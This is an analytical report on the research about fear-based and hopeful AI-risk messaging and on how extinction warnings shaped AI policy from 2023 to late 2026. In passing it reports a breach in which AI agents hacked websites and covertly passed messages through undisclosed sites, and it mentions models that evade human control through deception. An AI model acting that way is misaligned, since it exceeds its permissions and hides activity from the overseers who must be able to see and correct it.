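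The researchers then asked participants to rate their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and to say whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. As a fourth measure, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and each completed page funded a real tree.

The frightening message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten. It also led people to plant fewer trees than the control group did. Among participants who began with low or moderate belief in climate change, it reduced support for climate policies.

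The frightening message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel that planting a few trees was pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. People may also have run out of patience, because the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, five of the other interventions did better than the control group, but the frightening message did not.

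Sharing a warning is poor evidence that someone will do anything harder. The 169 million views of Coxon's thread show that it spread, but not that it led anyone to write to a legislator, change jobs or give money.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that even worried people may do nothing if they think their actions don't matter. In a later experiment with 7,624 Americans, they found ways to encourage both sharing and action without backfiring. But they measured intentions, whereas the earlier experiment asked participants to do some work.

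### Why AI may be different

This research is hard to apply to AI because the remedies differ. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, and researchers can show that it works. Individuals cannot protect themselves from superintelligence on their own, and experts disagree about whether a pause, a treaty or better safety research would be enough. Climate change is a closer comparison because it also needs collective action, but people can at least see floods and measure emissions.

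Most of the health studies were also short. In about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day people saw the message. A person who follows the news may see warnings about AI for years, and also see scientists call those warnings nonsense. Doctors seldom argue in public about whether smoking is dangerous, so we can learn little from a typical anti-smoking study about how people respond to a warning that experts dispute.

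### What experiments on AI messages have found

A master's student at Oxford ran one of the few tests that separated the effects of fear and hope. The student wrote three articles about catastrophic risk from AI and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one or join a control group. One article was frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third moved from fear to hope.

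The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Average support for the regulator was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although its lead over the other two could be due to chance. The student's analysis linked the hopeful article's effect partly to readers' belief that regulation would work.

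This fits Witte's model fairly well, but the student wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student also acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment measured opinions and intentions, so it can't show whether anyone acted.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about severe risks from AI, and questioned them before and after they read it. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming. They also had less confidence that safety testing can prevent harm. The study was inconclusive on whether their fear of losing control of AI changed, although such articles usually emphasise that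 danger.

These readers were unusually attentive. They were paid volunteers, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. A person who glances at a headline on a phone would probably change their mind less. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading the packet. Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group, and they found that headlines about extinction changed beliefs about extinction only slightly.

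Hou and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person changes readers' opinions. They edited neutral articles so that one version mentioned how models "think" and another mentioned the mechanisms behind them. Among 718 readers, the wording made little or no difference to opinions. Ball may still be right that calling AI systems "recruiters" and "coordinators" is inaccurate, but reading such language once doesn't seem to change people's views much.

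Stories about particular people may be more effective than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia in which every story about AI risks increased concern, but stories with identifiable victims increased it more than statistical ones. Extinction is harder to present this way because reporters can interview people AI has already harmed, while extinction has no victims yet.

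### Extinction compared with other themes

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings people find most compelling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared the messages, four at a time, in a maxdiff survey like Blue Rose's. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

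Existential risk is described in the paper's summary as the weakest theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the results section. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One odd message about AI as a therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a better message about extinction might have raised the average for existential risk.

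The method measures which messages people prefer but not how each message affects them. Someone who finds a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction may have been persuaded by both, or by neither. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. In their focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so even the theme people preferred most might not lead to much political action.

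Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction partly with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. In health research, Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found no clear support for any of them, though some of the comparisons included few studies. A simpler explanation is that people already know someone who has lost a job.

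The paper also argues that years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. Coxon's thread, posted ten months after the paper came out, attracted far more attention than those warnings. But the risk of extinction still had little influence on how people planned to vote that autumn, so the paper's argument about political action has held up better than its pessimism about attention.

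A campaign can combine several themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August, in which participants used dials to show their reactions as they listened. The consultancy found that liberals and conservatives both responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face breach, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the finding is worth testing in an experiment but isn't reliable on its own.

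### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Audience members were estimating the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded.

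The 20-point rise is misleading. People chose from seven ranges, and the paper reports the midpoint of the range that contained the median, which moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. If the middle person's estimate had risen from 59% to 61%, the published median would have risen from 50% to 70%. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

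| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher afterwards | Unchanged | Lower afterwards | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, which makes sense because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but two people are far too few to show a pattern.

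The audience differed greatly from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before the talk they already put the risk at ten times the median that Grace and colleagues found among AI researchers. About 180 people attended, but the researchers could match before-and-after answers for only 89. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk after the talk. Soares also gave the talk himself and co-wrote the paper.

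There was also no control group. Outside events had little chance to change people's minds in about an hour, but social pressure or answering the same question twice could have done so. A better study would randomly assign volunteers to this talk or to a talk on another subject, then ask everyone again a month later. It could also invite them to act, such as by writing to a representative, and count how many did.

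### The harms that critics describe

Frightening messages do frighten people. In the 71 samples that measured fear, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference of a full standard deviation between the groups, more than three times the effect on attitudes and behaviour. But that fear may fade within days. Newport's claim that AI companies profit from the anxiety of millions is about something more lasting, which an hour-long experiment can't measure. Researchers could test his claim by giving the same people a standard anxiety questionnaire every week and asking a random half of them to avoid news about AI.

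The evidence on fatalism, the belief that nothing will help, is mixed. The Doomsday packet reduced confidence in safety testing, one of the main proposed remedies. In Witte's terms, it made the threat seem greater and a solution seem weaker. But people who doubt safety testing may want something stronger, such as a pause. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article increased support for a pause and made people more likely to say they would read about AI risk and discuss it. These responses take little effort, and the climate experiment suggests that fear may do less to encourage more demanding ones.

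Critics also worry that people will stop trusting experts after repeated warnings of a disaster that doesn't come. The Oxford experiment gives slight evidence about trust. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, but the experiment tested a single article, not years of warnings.

The way the press words the warnings may affect how fast trust declines. If humanity survives past 2030, readers who remember Chen's exaggerated headline may conclude that Hubinger was wrong, which would damage his reputation even though he never gave 2030 as a deadline.

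The most serious charge against warnings about AI is that they lead to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and federal prosecutors said the suspect had been carrying a document about the danger AI posed to humanity. If their account is right, fear of AI was probably part of the motive. Even then, it would not be clear which warnings he had read, or whether he would have attacked someone else over a different cause. Allies of the industry went further and blamed the language of people who warn about extinction, but a single case can't establish that this language led to the attack.

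Violence is also hard to study with experiments because it is so rare. If a message led one reader in ten million to attack someone, a trial with 10,000 participants would almost certainly miss the effect, but a post that reached 100 million people could lead to ten attacks. So a message isn't shown to be safe just because no violence occurred when it was tested, and a few attacks don't show that warnings usually make people dangerous. Writers can still avoid suggesting that particular people deserve to be hurt, and doing so doesn't weaken a warning about AI.

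### Writing a better warning

Anyone issuing a warning should say who made the estimate, what outcome and time span it covers, and how uncertain it is. The main reason to include these details is accuracy, since none of the AI experiments above tested whether giving a number or admitting doubt makes a warning more persuasive. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people Hubinger's warning with and without his figure, and with and without other forecasters' much lower estimates.

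The health research gives better support for including something readers can do. A reporter covering Hubinger's post could have written: "Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, personally thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Panels of forecasters have given much lower figures. Senator Bernie Sanders has promised a bill to pause AI development, and voters can tell their representatives whether they support it." These three sentences give readers something to do whether or not they agree with Sanders.

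Claims about the suggested action also have to be honest. A health campaign can promise that a vaccine works, but nobody can promise that a pause or a safety test would prevent extinction. A writer can say that a measure might reduce the risk, explain why, and include the main objection to it. This may persuade fewer people than a false promise would.

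## What the warnings have changed in law and policy

Before a warning about AI changes what companies may do, politicians have to notice it, a committee or government has to hold a hearing or summit, somebody has to draft a bill, legislators have to pass it, and officials have to enforce it. Only a few in every hundred bills in the US Congress become law, so a burst of speeches and new bills is weak evidence that anything has changed. A president can skip some of these stages by signing an executive order, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly.

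### From the pause letter to California's SB 53

No frontier lab stopped training for six months, as the pause letter of March 2023 had asked, and no government forced one to. Dario Amodei later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

The one-sentence statement on extinction had more effect, although it proposed no policy. Within two days Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was "looking very carefully" at the risk, and a week later he announced an international summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm. Britain also founded the AI Safety Institute, now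 the AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had announced in April 2023, before the statement appeared, so the statement can't have been its only cause. The institute has lasted better than the summits' focus on safety. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

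President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further because companies had to obey it. Developers had to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any model was then known to have used. The order's definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception. The warnings were not Biden's only source of worry. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and seen "plenty more to worry about". On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled the order along with other Biden-era actions, nearly 80 in all. The Commerce Department's AI safety institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

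California's SB 1047 came closer to what people who fear extinction wanted. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down their largest models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether anyone was using them for something risky. But he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of academics for a better approach. Their report shaped SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto.

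SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides requiring the safety plans and incident reports, it protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

### Bad bills or modest rules

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt at the end of 2024, argued that people who fear extinction repeatedly frighten politicians into supporting strict rules, and that the politicians later regret it. Her two examples are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047. She quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, saying that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high", and a report in which Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, complained that regulation is especially burdensome for young technology companies.

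The European example is weak because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and much of it concerns uses such as hiring, policing and credit. Mazzini may be right that the Act is too broad, but warnings about extinction did not cause that. Weiss-Blatt also credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with persuading the EU to cover general-purpose models. That may be partly true, though officials were already discussing the idea in 2022, when OpenAI lobbied against a version of it.

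Her argument is stronger for proposals that never became law. The Center for AI Safety proposed a ban on open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, which would have outlawed Meta's Llama 2, and another group asked for a twenty-year pause. An investor she quotes complained that the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Such proposals made it easier for academics and start-ups to unite against SB 1047. But the thresholds governments adopted, 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in the United States, were a hundred and a thousand times higher than the Center's, and developers who crossed them faced extra duties, not a ban.

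Supporters of regulation can point out that the veto of SB 1047 led to a narrower law, SB 53. It is harder to show that SB 53 has made anyone safer. California could help by publishing how many incident reports it has received and whether any led a company to change something.

The backlash also had lasting effects. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force in the House of Representatives advised against "undue burdens on developers in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". A year later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The task force's wording suggested that a clear demonstration of risk might change its position, and the break-ins of summer 2026 came closer to providing one than any earlier event.

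### Congress in September 2026

Within three days of Jacob Coxon's thread, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that by the next day Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

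A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still wanted a special committee on AI, because it would save staff from having to learn the subject.

President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reported that he was worried about losing to China. In a post on 14 September, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but other people take such unusual calls as a sign that the executives are sincere.

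Amodei had published his essay two days earlier, proposing three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its competitors did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, since some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

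Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading lab loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down together, which is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace but doesn't make the proposed pace wrong.

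On 15 September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also describes renewed interest in a House bill that would make developers build in a "kill switch", and in the Frontier Act, a broader bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Senator John Kennedy planned his own kill-switch bill. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators expected no early votes on his bill, Hawley's or Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

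Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Senators would therefore hear from speakers who had no lab to promote but could not answer for what the labs had done.

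The House had only four working days between the thread and the election. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar admitted that their talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Congress rarely passes a major law on any subject in three weeks, so its failure to do so in September is little evidence of how seriously members took the warnings.

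### The White House accord

On the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump brought executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI to the White House to sign a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised four layers of control over advanced AI, including internal safeguards, independent audits and oversight by their boards. The agreement is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

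Trump also signed an executive order that day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order has no effect on safety, but it could confuse the public debate, because a call to ban superintelligence now sounds like a call to ban all AI, including spam filters.

On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had dismissed the September warnings as a "doom loop".

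Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord did not slow anyone down, but it has become firmer since. By early December the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release. If so, an administration that called the danger a hoax is supervising AI more closely than the government did under Biden's order. No law requires this supervision, so the administration can end it at any time.

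The White House also agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). About two weeks earlier, Trump had cited China's refusal to restrain AI as a reason for America not to restrain it either.

### Bills after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January. Sanders told CNN that AI had been "a major campaign issue all over the country" (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue, and the polls support this.

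The bills have become more specific since September. Hashim and colleagues compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (House, both parties) | Adam Schiff (Senate, Democrat) | Lori Trahan (House, Democrat) |
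| State in early December | Discussion draft | New bill | Revised version |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would stop states from passing stronger laws, although Congress had considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws the year before. Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the new version.

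The SAFE AI Act is the only one that deals directly with AI systems building better AI systems. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November, they would be 32 times as long by then. The commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, so the delay matters most for the routine tests that would show when to use them.

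In his second essay, from November, Amodei asks for much the same things: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on liability and on leaving states free to act, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". People who fear extinction therefore remain dissatisfied with the most ambitious proposals that a lab supports, and Congress has not passed even a modest proposal.

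### Testing cause and effect

The seven weeks between the events that alarmed Coxon and his thread are the best evidence for separating their effects. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Ted Lieu and Obernolte introduced AI bills two days later, and the employees' letter followed within a week, so the breach could prompt action without Coxon. But the surge of lawmakers demanding action came only after his thread. The summer recess doesn't explain the delay, because House members were also in recess the week of the thread and still posted on X.

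Even this comparison is imperfect, because some lawmakers may have been reacting to other news about the breach. Stan reports that in the week of the thread, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten other websites that the company had not disclosed.

Their stated reasons mostly point to the break-ins. In their letter, Hawley and Blumenthal cite "rogue AI agent swarms" that hacked websites, not the thread. Sanders said his briefing would cover the recent incident as well as the dangers to humanity. Amodei says he changed his mind about pacing because AI has progressed faster since the summer and because of the Hugging Face breach. He doesn't give Coxon as a reason. These may not be their real reasons, since a documented hack is easier to defend in public than a stranger's prediction. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025,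 almost a year before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

California's legislature had almost certainly passed the bill setting rules for independent AI auditors before Coxon wrote the thread, because it finishes almost all its voting by 31 August in election years. The Korea Daily reported the law's enactment two days after the thread, in the same article as the warnings, which could mislead readers into thinking the warnings prompted the law.

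Worries about AI that don't involve extinction have also moved legislators, sometimes further than the extinction warnings have. The most one-sided vote in Congress on AI came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort, argued that the freeze would leave children and musicians unprotected. In September 2026, the only AI measure Johnson scheduled for the House floor was a narrow bill about data centres, which voters were already fighting in their own towns.

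Experiments on legislators give some idea of what a warning can do. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy, and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. That fits the response to Coxon, who offered a personal story and little new evidence. The study didn't measure votes, but *Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, did. Constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and the calls raised support for it by about 12 percentage points. If this carries over to AI, a thread matters more when it leads voters to call their representatives than when legislators read it themselves. Neither experiment tested warnings of extinction. Campaigners could test them by randomly choosing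 which offices to contact about the SAFE AI Act, then counting the co-sponsors in each group.

The evidence that the extinction warnings influenced policy is strongest for the British summit, since Sunak responded to the statement publicly and announced the summit days later. The evidence is also good for SB 1047, because an organisation that issued the warnings helped to write it, and weaker for its successor, SB 53. The rules on the largest models in Biden's order reflect fears about losing control, but its sections on fraud, bias and jobs would probably have existed without the warnings.

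The September accord would probably not have taken the same form without the warnings. Three weeks earlier, the administration was still calling them fearmongering, and Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But the dates don't show whether the White House was responding to Coxon, Amodei, the break-ins or an election five weeks away. Memos or drafts from those three weeks would be better evidence.

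Whatever Congress does in 2027 will be even harder to attribute to the warnings. A Democratic majority can hold hearings and force votes, but the voters who made that possible were mostly thinking about the economy. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to become law.
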